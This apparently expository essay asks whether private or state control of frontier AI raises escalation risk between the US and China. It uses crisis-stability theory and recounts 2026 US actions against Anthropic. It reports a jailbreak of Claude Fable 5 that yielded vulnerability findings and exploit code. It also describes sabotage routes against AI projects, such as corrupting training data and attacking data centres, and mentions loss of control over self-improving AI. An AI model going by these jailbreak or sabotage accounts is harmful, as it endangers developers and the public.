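# Private or State Control of Frontier AI and the Risk of Escalation Between Great Powers

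## Crisis stability and what it means to control frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A developer makes such a system by training a large neural network with great quantities of data and computing power, which produces a file of numbers called the model weights. For security purposes, anyone who copies the weights has the model and does not need to repeat the training.

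Private companies build most frontier AI systems, while the governments of the United States and China take a growing part in deciding how companies release and use them. This has opened a dispute over whether a confrontation between great powers would be more likely to escalate if private firms held the strongest AI or if states ran it themselves. No great powers have yet gone through a crisis over frontier AI, so the arguments draw on theories developed for nuclear weapons, on the history of other technologies and, to a lesser extent, on what AI systems and their owners have done so far.

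### Crisis stability, arms races and two kinds of early attack

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation expects to gain by striking or escalating first. Glasser, in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, describes crisis instability as the existence of incentives to strike first in a crisis. Because the term covers only incentives, two hostile states in an arms race can be stable as long as each is sure that attacking would ruin it, and two lightly armed states on decent terms are unstable if whoever strikes first would win.

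Slowing an arms race is a separate goal from crisis stability, and it can make a crisis worse. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, warned that concern about surprise attack can lead to the opposite advice from concern about disarmament, using a limit on missile numbers as his example. To illustrate with invented figures, say each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to threaten convincing retaliation. If both sides have 400, an attacker who fires everything leaves the victim about 200, enough to retaliate. If a treaty cuts both sides to 150, the same attack leaves about 75, which is too few, so the treaty has slowed the race but made a first strike more tempting. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprinted essay from 1960, drew a more hopeful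 lesson from the same distinction, that enemies can cooperate against surprise attack without either giving up a national military policy.

Strategists also distinguish two motives for attacking early. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Karl Mueller discusses both in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful, while preventive war usually is not, and he regards preventive attack as the path to war most closely tied to the AI race. He uses "preventive attack" loosely to include sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination as well as missile strikes. Crisis stability in the strict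 sense concerns pre-emption, but a state that has begun to think about a rival's future strength can easily start a crisis in which both sides fear a first strike.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for RAND, Schelling (1958) examined how two sides that both want peace could end up shooting. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may think that the other is about to fire, or that the other thinks *he* is about to fire, so each has a reason to fire first.

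A model simpler than Schelling's own makes the reasoning exact. Let peace cost a side 0. Let striking first cost it F, and let suffering the first strike cost it S, where S is larger than F because surprise helps the attacker. The side believes that the other will strike with probability p. If it strikes, it pays F for certain. If it waits, it pays S with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of waiting is pS. Striking is the cheaper choice when pS is greater than F, that is, when

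p > F/S.

For example, if F = 60 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.6, and leaders who put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent will wait. If a new weapon, or a new belief about a weapon, cuts F to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3. The same leaders now do better by attacking, even though they are no more aggressive and still put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent.

Schelling expresses the condition as the ratio of the loss from wrongly attacking to the loss from wrongly failing to attack. In the simple model, a needless attack loses F. Waiting when one should have struck loses S − F, the difference between being struck first and striking first. With F = 60 and S = 100, the losses are 60 and 40, which gives odds of three to two, or the same probability of 0.6 as before.

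Forces that can survive an attack and retaliate raise F, the loss from striking first, toward S, the loss from being struck first. The surer the retaliation, the closer F comes to S, and when the two are equal, only certainty of being attacked could justify striking. But *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) observes that even a state that knows it will suffer terrible retaliation may still strike first if going first reduces its losses, say from 100 to 60, and war seems likely enough.

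So far p has been taken as given. Schelling tried to model how it might rise as each side's fear adds to the other's until both are certain of war, and found that players who calculate do not produce this spiral. He gave each player a known chance of attacking for no good reason, which could stand for madness, error or a hidden taste for war. Peace was worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. When the chance of a senseless attack is 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking 0.4. Both hold back, and because each can see that the other will, neither has anything further to fear. Once the chance on either side passes 0.5, both attack at once. Below that threshold, fear of the other side's fear does not add to the risk of attack. Powell later identified four general conditions under which a confrontation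 stays completely stable even though there is an advantage in striking first.

The spiral returns when the players are imperfect. A nervous man becomes more likely to fire as he gets more frightened, and his trembling frightens the man opposite. A governing body that decides by vote can behave the same way if its members have different breaking points and attendance depends partly on chance. Schelling's most telling example is a warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. As leaders grow more afraid of attack, they require less evidence before responding, which makes them more likely to attack by mistake. The other side has to allow for that risk, so its leaders require less evidence too.

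Schelling also argues that where neither side can rule out a senseless attack, each may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### Two routes to war between rational states

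Schelling's players already face each other with guns drawn. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked an earlier question, which is why leaders who know that war is costly don't first settle on terms both sides would prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, so both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 30, and many divisions do. Fearon argues that rational states miss such a deal in essentially two ways.

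One cause of war is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have a motive to bluff or hide what they know to get a better deal, so their claims are hard to believe. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise with Russia, and they were stronger than the Russians thought. Saying so would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

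The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown. This can happen even when the two sides agree about the facts. Suppose the disputed good yields 1 unit of value a year forever, and each state values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. One state is declining, and has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 per cent chance from next year on. Each side loses 1 unit by fighting.

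- If the declining state fights now, it expects half of 10, less 1, which is 4.
- If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 1 to it, and the rising state need offer no more than that. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9, or 1.9.

The declining state therefore fights, even though a deal exists that would be better for both. The rising state could give up everything this year and a third of the yield in every later year, which would leave the declining state with 4 and itself with 6, compared with the 4 it expects from war. But it cannot commit to keep giving up that third once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it expects no later attack. The rising state can sometimes solve this problem by giving away part of the source of its new strength, as European powers did when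 they let rivals take compensating territory.

Pre-emption is a commitment problem too. If attacking first raised a state's chance of victory to 60 per cent in the earlier dispute over 100, each side would refuse any offer below 40, and the range of possible deals would shrink from 30–70 to 40–60. If it raised the chance to 75 per cent, each would demand at least 55, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so extreme. European leaders in 1914 exaggerated the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology for years, and the worry became prominent only late in the July crisis. He thinks such advantages do harm by leaving less room for a settlement when other things go wrong. Preventive motives seem more common to him. German leaders, for example, risked a general war partly because they feared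 the growth of Russian power.

Fearon allowed for a third route to war, disputes over things that can't be divided, but found it less convincing. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are also commitment problems, which leaves two routes.

### What AI does to a crisis, whoever owns it

Much of the writing on AI and war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a race towards such systems could make war more likely, none of which depends on who owns the systems.

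An AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. Rendall and colleagues worry that some state, most plausibly a weak one that is losing ground, might hand over nuclear launch decisions to AI despite the assurances several governments have given. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. As in Schelling's seagull example, leaders in a hurry have worse evidence, so they face a harsher choice between missing an attack and mistaking something else for one.

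Unlike planes and missiles, AI also "escapes easy counting", in their phrase. Tests of an AI system's capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments can therefore disagree about the balance of power and each expect to win. One of them might even enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. This is an acute form of Fearon's problem of private information, since neither side can be sure of its own strength, let alone the other's.

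Another fear is a sudden shift in power. AI systems that help build better AI systems might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which one country pulls far ahead within a short time. This would be an extreme case of the commitment problem, because power would shift so fast. People also fear particular capabilities, such as finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or building a missile shield without gaps. Either would lower F for the side that had it. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears could make states quick to strike even if the fears were unjustified. This fits the model, because F is whatever leaders believe it to be.

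All of this is inference, and the same authors give reasons to discount part of it. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think war becomes more plausible if an intelligence explosion is plainly under way. They also grant that AI might help governments monitor arms control and avoid misjudgements. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and sometimes could not. AGI's arrival might not be a single event, or one that outsiders could observe. The difficulty of turning AGI into power weakens the case for panic, but the counting problem gets worse if outsiders can't tell when AGI has arrived.

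Fearon responds to the strongest of these fears in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, where he argues that AGI will not undo mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed, and the attacker could not rehearse them. The defender also has inexpensive countermeasures, such as decoys, random changes of plan and command systems with no connection to outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and a determined state could get around even perfect missile defences by smuggling a bomb in. As evidence, Fearon cites North Korea, which nobody dares to invade even though its economy is tiny compared with those of its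 rivals.

This is a good argument about what a first strike would achieve, but it is less informative about crises. Fearon concedes that reciprocal fear in an intense crisis remains a risk and that a temptation to strike first can increase it. He also accepts that the measures states take to restore their deterrents may create new dangers. There may also be a delay between a new capability and its countermeasure, and leaders who believe that F has dropped from 60 to 30 will act on the lower figure, whatever engineers later conclude. In the same volume, Mueller argues more generally that the real rate of progress towards AGI matters less to deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it.

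Political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the unusual argument in her chapter that faster development would reduce the risk of escalation by shortening the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Once AGI existed, she argues, governments could use it to simulate how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes. Her argument depends on rivals being able to track each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training runs, the use of computing power and similar signs. Brundage replies elsewhere in the volume that speed leads developers to cut corners on safety, and the editors wonder whether competitive pressure would let anyone stay transparent.

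The conclusion seems to depend mostly on that condition. Fast progress in secret would leave everyone as ignorant as before, with less time to find out. Even when progress is visible, which eases the problem of private information, its speed makes the shift in power from one year to the next larger, and a large shift is what made the declining state fight in the worked example. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away; a year later, Rendall and colleagues reported that many people expect it within a decade. If those people are right, fast progress may come without anyone choosing it, and the open question is how much of it rivals will be able to see.

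### The parts of control

Kreps discusses ownership only briefly. She writes that because companies lead the development of AI and follow their own timetables, signals between governments could weaken, and a corporate misstep could start an escalation that no government intended. Mueller remarks that China's AI sector is more centrally controlled than America's, and that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could make effective use of an AGI that an American company had built. Control consists of at least five separate things, but Kreps and Mueller both treat it as a single thing that a company or a government has.

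| Part of control | What it covers | How it bears on a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Legal title to the model and the profits from it | Shapes motives, but gives nobody the power to act by itself |
| Custody | Physical possession of the weights | Decides who can run, move, delete or lose the model |
| Authority over release | The decision to publish a model, sell access to it or keep it inside | Affects how much a rival can learn about capabilities |
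| Authority over use | The decision on which tasks the model may perform and for whom | Decides who could order, or refuse, a cyber operation or military task |
| Number of organisations and sites | How many bodies develop frontier AI, and in how many places | Affects how many actors a rival must watch and how much one attack could destroy |

Under private control, companies own the models, hold the weights and decide on release and use. Under state control, a government holds those powers, whether or not it owns the company. Most arrangements fall somewhere between, and the United States and China divide the powers differently. For example, a government can forbid a release while the company still owns the model and holds the weights. A model can also belong to a company but run on a closed military network, where the company's staff can neither see what officers do with it nor switch it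 off. "Soft nationalization" sometimes refers to the gradual growth of government power over firms that stay privately owned. The term could fit two countries whose governments hold quite different powers. That difference would matter to a rival, because custody of the weights and authority over use might give the other country's military a new weapon, while a ban on release would not.

Private or state ownership does not determine how many organisations build frontier AI or how many sites they use. One firm could build all of a country's frontier AI, or five competing firms could. A state could run one central project or several laboratories that compete for its favour. The number of sites can also vary separately from the number of organisations. A single company with one set of decision-makers might keep copies of its weights in ten data centres, giving a rival ten targets, while five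 state laboratories with separate research teams might share one campus and present a single target.

These differences affect different parts of the first-strike model. Spreading a programme across more sites makes it harder to destroy in one blow, so an attacker gains less by going first. Adding organisations increases the number of people whose actions a rival could mistake for the start of an attack, which can raise p even while the extra sites keep F up. Neither effect comes from private ownership itself, but the usual comparison between several competing companies and a single state project changes both the owner and the number of organisations. Isolating the effect of ownership would require comparing one firm with one state project, or several firms with several state laboratories, while keeping the number of sites the same.

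## Who holds these powers in the United States and China

In both countries, several competing companies build and own frontier AI while the government holds some of the other powers, so neither offers a clean comparison between private and state control. The US government gained most of its share in a few months of 2026.

### Ownership

Private money pays for most American AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Public funding drove earlier strategic technologies such as nuclear physics and space exploration, so Washington has a weaker claim to AI than it had to those.

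The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in early June 2026 President Trump became interested in government equity stakes in the leading laboratories. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. By the start of July, OpenAI wanted the government to take 5 per cent of the company, according to Fortune (2026). A stake of that size would give the Treasury a share of the profits but would not normally let officials decide what the company releases or to whom.

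China's leading developers are also private or partly private companies, and the 2025 Private Economy Promotion Law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. The Chinese government could take over an AI developer far more easily than the American government could. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government has little reason to do so, because it can already steer these companies and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make them valuable.

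### Custody

Developers in both countries generally hold the weights of their own models but often run them on machines owned by someone else. American developers depend on a handful of cloud companies, which gives those companies influence over what happens to a model.

Military use complicates custody further. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives an unusually detailed account of how such use works. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a family of Anthropic models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's limits on use are purely contractual. The company has no back door into a model once it is running in a national security system, and it cannot directly see what the military does with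 it. The software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot stop the model from answering.

The developer still controls the next version. When Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no remote "kill switch", the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model. They wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points are true, and they matter more for AI than for a missile. An army with a copy of the weights can keep using the model even if the developer objects, but the copy will soon be out of date because the field moves so fast.

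Several Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, so anyone can hold a copy, including the Chinese army and foreign governments. The Chinese state is also pressing the largest state-owned companies to invest in computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for leasing such capacity and for monitoring and allocating it nationally. A company that trains a model on machines rented from the state still owns the weights, but it needs the state's cooperation to train its next model.

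### Release in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to some AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends government networks, was to help develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Its director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that nothing in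 this part authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce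 Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company was complying but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government should be able to block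 unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Daily negotiations followed. On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, though Rasser dates the return to June 30. By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

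Outsiders still can't judge whether the alarm was justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but the government published no evidence against them. The government may also have been worried about who had access to Mythos. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials were concerned that it had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

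The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick's letter seems to have been an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Four members of the House of Representatives asked for the factual basis of the order, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Rasser points out that when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether any export takes place. One of Anthropic's customers sued over this on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

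The Commerce Department was therefore able to stop a release within about a day of the first warning, without a hearing or any public evidence. This was technically compatible with the President's recent disclaimer of a licensing system, which covered only one section of his own order and did not change export control law. But nobody had settled who should check a warning like Amazon's, how dangerous a model had to be to justify stopping it, or what a company had to do to make its model available again. The government also did not fully control the result. Its ban covered only foreigners, but it led to a global shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign.

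Within two weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, though it said it would rather not release models this way, and began with about 20 companies. After further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official denied that anyone had given OpenAI clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Yet Lutnick had just said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise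 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. OpenAI was probably free to refuse, but a competitor had just lost its two best models overnight.

Washington has done little since to make the rules clearer. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its August 1 deadline but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. American companies formally decide when to release a model, but in practice the government can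 delay them, and no published standard lets them predict when it will.

### Release in China

Since 2023 China has required its companies to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The United States has no equivalent. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes a commentator who describes voluntary review as "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". The export order showed that American officials can block a model they dislike, but not that they can demand every model for inspection in advance. Chinese regulators routinely learn of a service before it launches. This should make a sudden recall less necessary, though registration gives them less control over a model whose weights its developer has already published.

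### Use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible.

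In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

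Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled it a supply chain risk under two laws. A memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, cited the refusal and the company's ability to change its models. Michael also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Press reports in the court record link the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

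Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She struck down the label issued under one law, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic straight after condemning it, telling the company "we are very close here", and were still discussing work with it on Mythos. In Washington, an appeals court panel voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other label, issued under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a supply chain risk includes the possibility that a supplier will alter a product so that it fails to do its job, and that the supplier's motives are irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover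 a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This is a heavy penalty for refusing a contract term, but it does not force the company to supply anything. A developer willing to accept such losses can still keep its next model out of military hands, but it has much less power over a model it has already handed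 over. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in a statement from the institute that a company should not be able to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic had the contractual right to object, but no technical means of stopping an operation that broke its terms.

Anthropic and the Pentagon kept cooperating despite the quarrel. Segal writes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the Pentagon imposed the label. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It also says that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help.

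### Use: Chinese laboratories and the military

In official statements on military AI, China calls for "safe, reliable, controllable" systems and reserves final authority for the state. A Chinese laboratory would directly challenge the principle of state authority if it published a list of military uses it would not allow.

Sources disagree about how much China's leading AI laboratories do for the military. Segal describes a comprehensive plan of "military-civil fusion", developed over the past decade, which speeds the flow of civilian technologies such as AI to the People's Liberation Army. He sees "little question" that the Communist Party is in command. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, and contrasts this with the close ties between American laboratories and the Pentagon.

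The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Segal describes national policy and who gives the orders, and he does not name a laboratory that has worked for the army. The Cairo Review describes what the laboratories have visibly done, but work of this kind would often be secret. "Deeply involved" also leaves room for smaller contracts. If a developer has published a model's weights, the army can adapt the model without the developer's help, so military use of a Chinese model would not prove that its developer had cooperated. These sources support the claim that the party could call on the laboratories if it wanted to, but they do not establish how often it has.

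### Soft nationalization and its legal tools

Many writers describe this growth of government power in the United States as soft nationalization. The Cairo Review divides it into stages. The government first gains the right to monitor laboratories through reports and tests. It then attaches conditions to releases and customers. Later it brings the laboratories into its own operations, with classified development and priority access to chips and electricity. It would seize a company only if these measures failed or in a crisis, although a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

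By late 2026 Washington had reached parts of all three stages without a new law to cover them. It has mostly relied on three older tools:

- **The Defense Production Act** dates from 1950 and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share safety test results and information about large computing clusters, in an order that Trump later revoked. Hegseth's threat went much further, since it would have dictated the terms on which a company supplied its model. He did not carry it out, so the courts have not had to decide whether the Act allows this.
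- **Export controls** restrict who may receive a technology. They work quickly and can stop a release, as Anthropic found, but they cannot make a company build a model or hand it over.
- **Procurement** gives the government power as a customer. It can insist on "any lawful use" and exclude a supplier that refuses. This works best on companies that want defence contracts, or whose other customers have them.

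Each tool applies to a different power, and none transfers ownership. The government still depends on the companies' cooperation for much of what it wants, such as access to unreleased models.

China exercises these powers more through routine than confrontation, an approach The Cairo Review calls steering. Registration lets regulators see new services. Government purchasing rewards companies that build what the state wants, and access to state computing capacity can do the same. Data rules and cybersecurity reviews give officials more grounds to intervene. Officials can also use the party's informal channels into private companies to make their wishes known without a formal order, and companies that depend on the state for customers, permits and computing power have good reason to listen.

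This gives Beijing more control than Washington has, but officials can compel a laboratory to cooperate more easily than they can make it good at research. The best Chinese laboratories need engineers who could work elsewhere, room to experiment and contact with programmers abroad, and heavy supervision puts all of these at risk. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable laboratory resisted guidance or if war broke out over Taiwan. Even then, it predicts, Beijing would first tighten licensing, require access for the government and give managers direct instructions, while leaving the company in private hands.

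## The argument that private development lowers the danger

Much American opposition to state control of AI has little to do with war. A clear example is *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published four days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Thierer was responding to proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and he also rejects smaller equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships".

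Thierer argues that if the government part-owned AI companies, officials would start deciding which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to pursue, and that innovation would suffer. He also worries about political favouritism and censorship. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he fears that officials would use a stake in an AI company to put similar pressure on it over its models' output.

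He treats foreign rivals mainly as competitors that America has to beat, though he also cites the Chinese Communist Party's control of information as a warning. He does not discuss whether state control would make war more likely. Even if he is right about innovation and free speech, a crisis could still end in either war or peace. If private competition does produce better AI, it might strengthen a rival's motive for preventive attack, since in Fearon's account, a declining state fights because the other side is growing stronger.

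The case that private development makes escalation less likely has to draw on other writers, most of whom were addressing different questions. The strongest version is that a government crash programme shows rivals that the state wants AI for strategic purposes and gives them an obvious target. Companies, by contrast, sell and publish their work, so rivals can see what exists and often buy it. The argument also holds that companies with foreign customers and investors lose money in a confrontation, and that when several companies hold the technology, no single leader can quickly turn it into a weapon.

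### A declared bid for dominance

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that the government would use the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily find the site, and rivals could attack it. The project's stated aim would be a lasting monopoly on power, and the authors do not expect China to wait while Washington either achieved it or lost control of the AI. Even if the project never produced a superintelligence, Beijing might treat the attempt as a severe escalation. Within the United States, the authors prefer light legislation, such as mandatory testing, to nationalization.

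Their objection belongs to a wider theory, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They claim that a form of deterrence already exists, because any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals would fear that the project might work and leave them at the winner's mercy, or that its developers might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Saboteurs would probably begin with spying. They could then secretly corrupt training data or degrade a training run, and later openly launch cyberattacks on cooling and power systems. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the theory, if each state expects all this, none will make the bid.

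This part of the case favours private companies only if rivals judge an AI project by who sponsors it, and showing that they do would take evidence about how governments perceive each other. A worried Chinese official could also find alarming statements from private executives. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects".

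Companies also plan to do what MAIM is meant to deter. The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research autonomously and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that it will fail. MAIM therefore also applies to private projects, especially once a rival believes that a company's success would strengthen its home government. A rival of the United States could cite the Pentagon's contracts and the NSA's reported use of Mythos. Sabotage might also increase state control. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role in managing the geopolitical risks of AI if China starts sabotaging American projects.

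The best reply is that a company's work still looks like ordinary business. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that governments treat AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. A state would find it harder to justify bombing a commercial data centre than a military project whose declared aim was dominance. This advantage of private development mostly protects against open attack. Cyberattacks are already normal, as Delaney notes, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden needs no public excuse. The protection may also not last, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war.

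### Whether the threat of sabotage would hold

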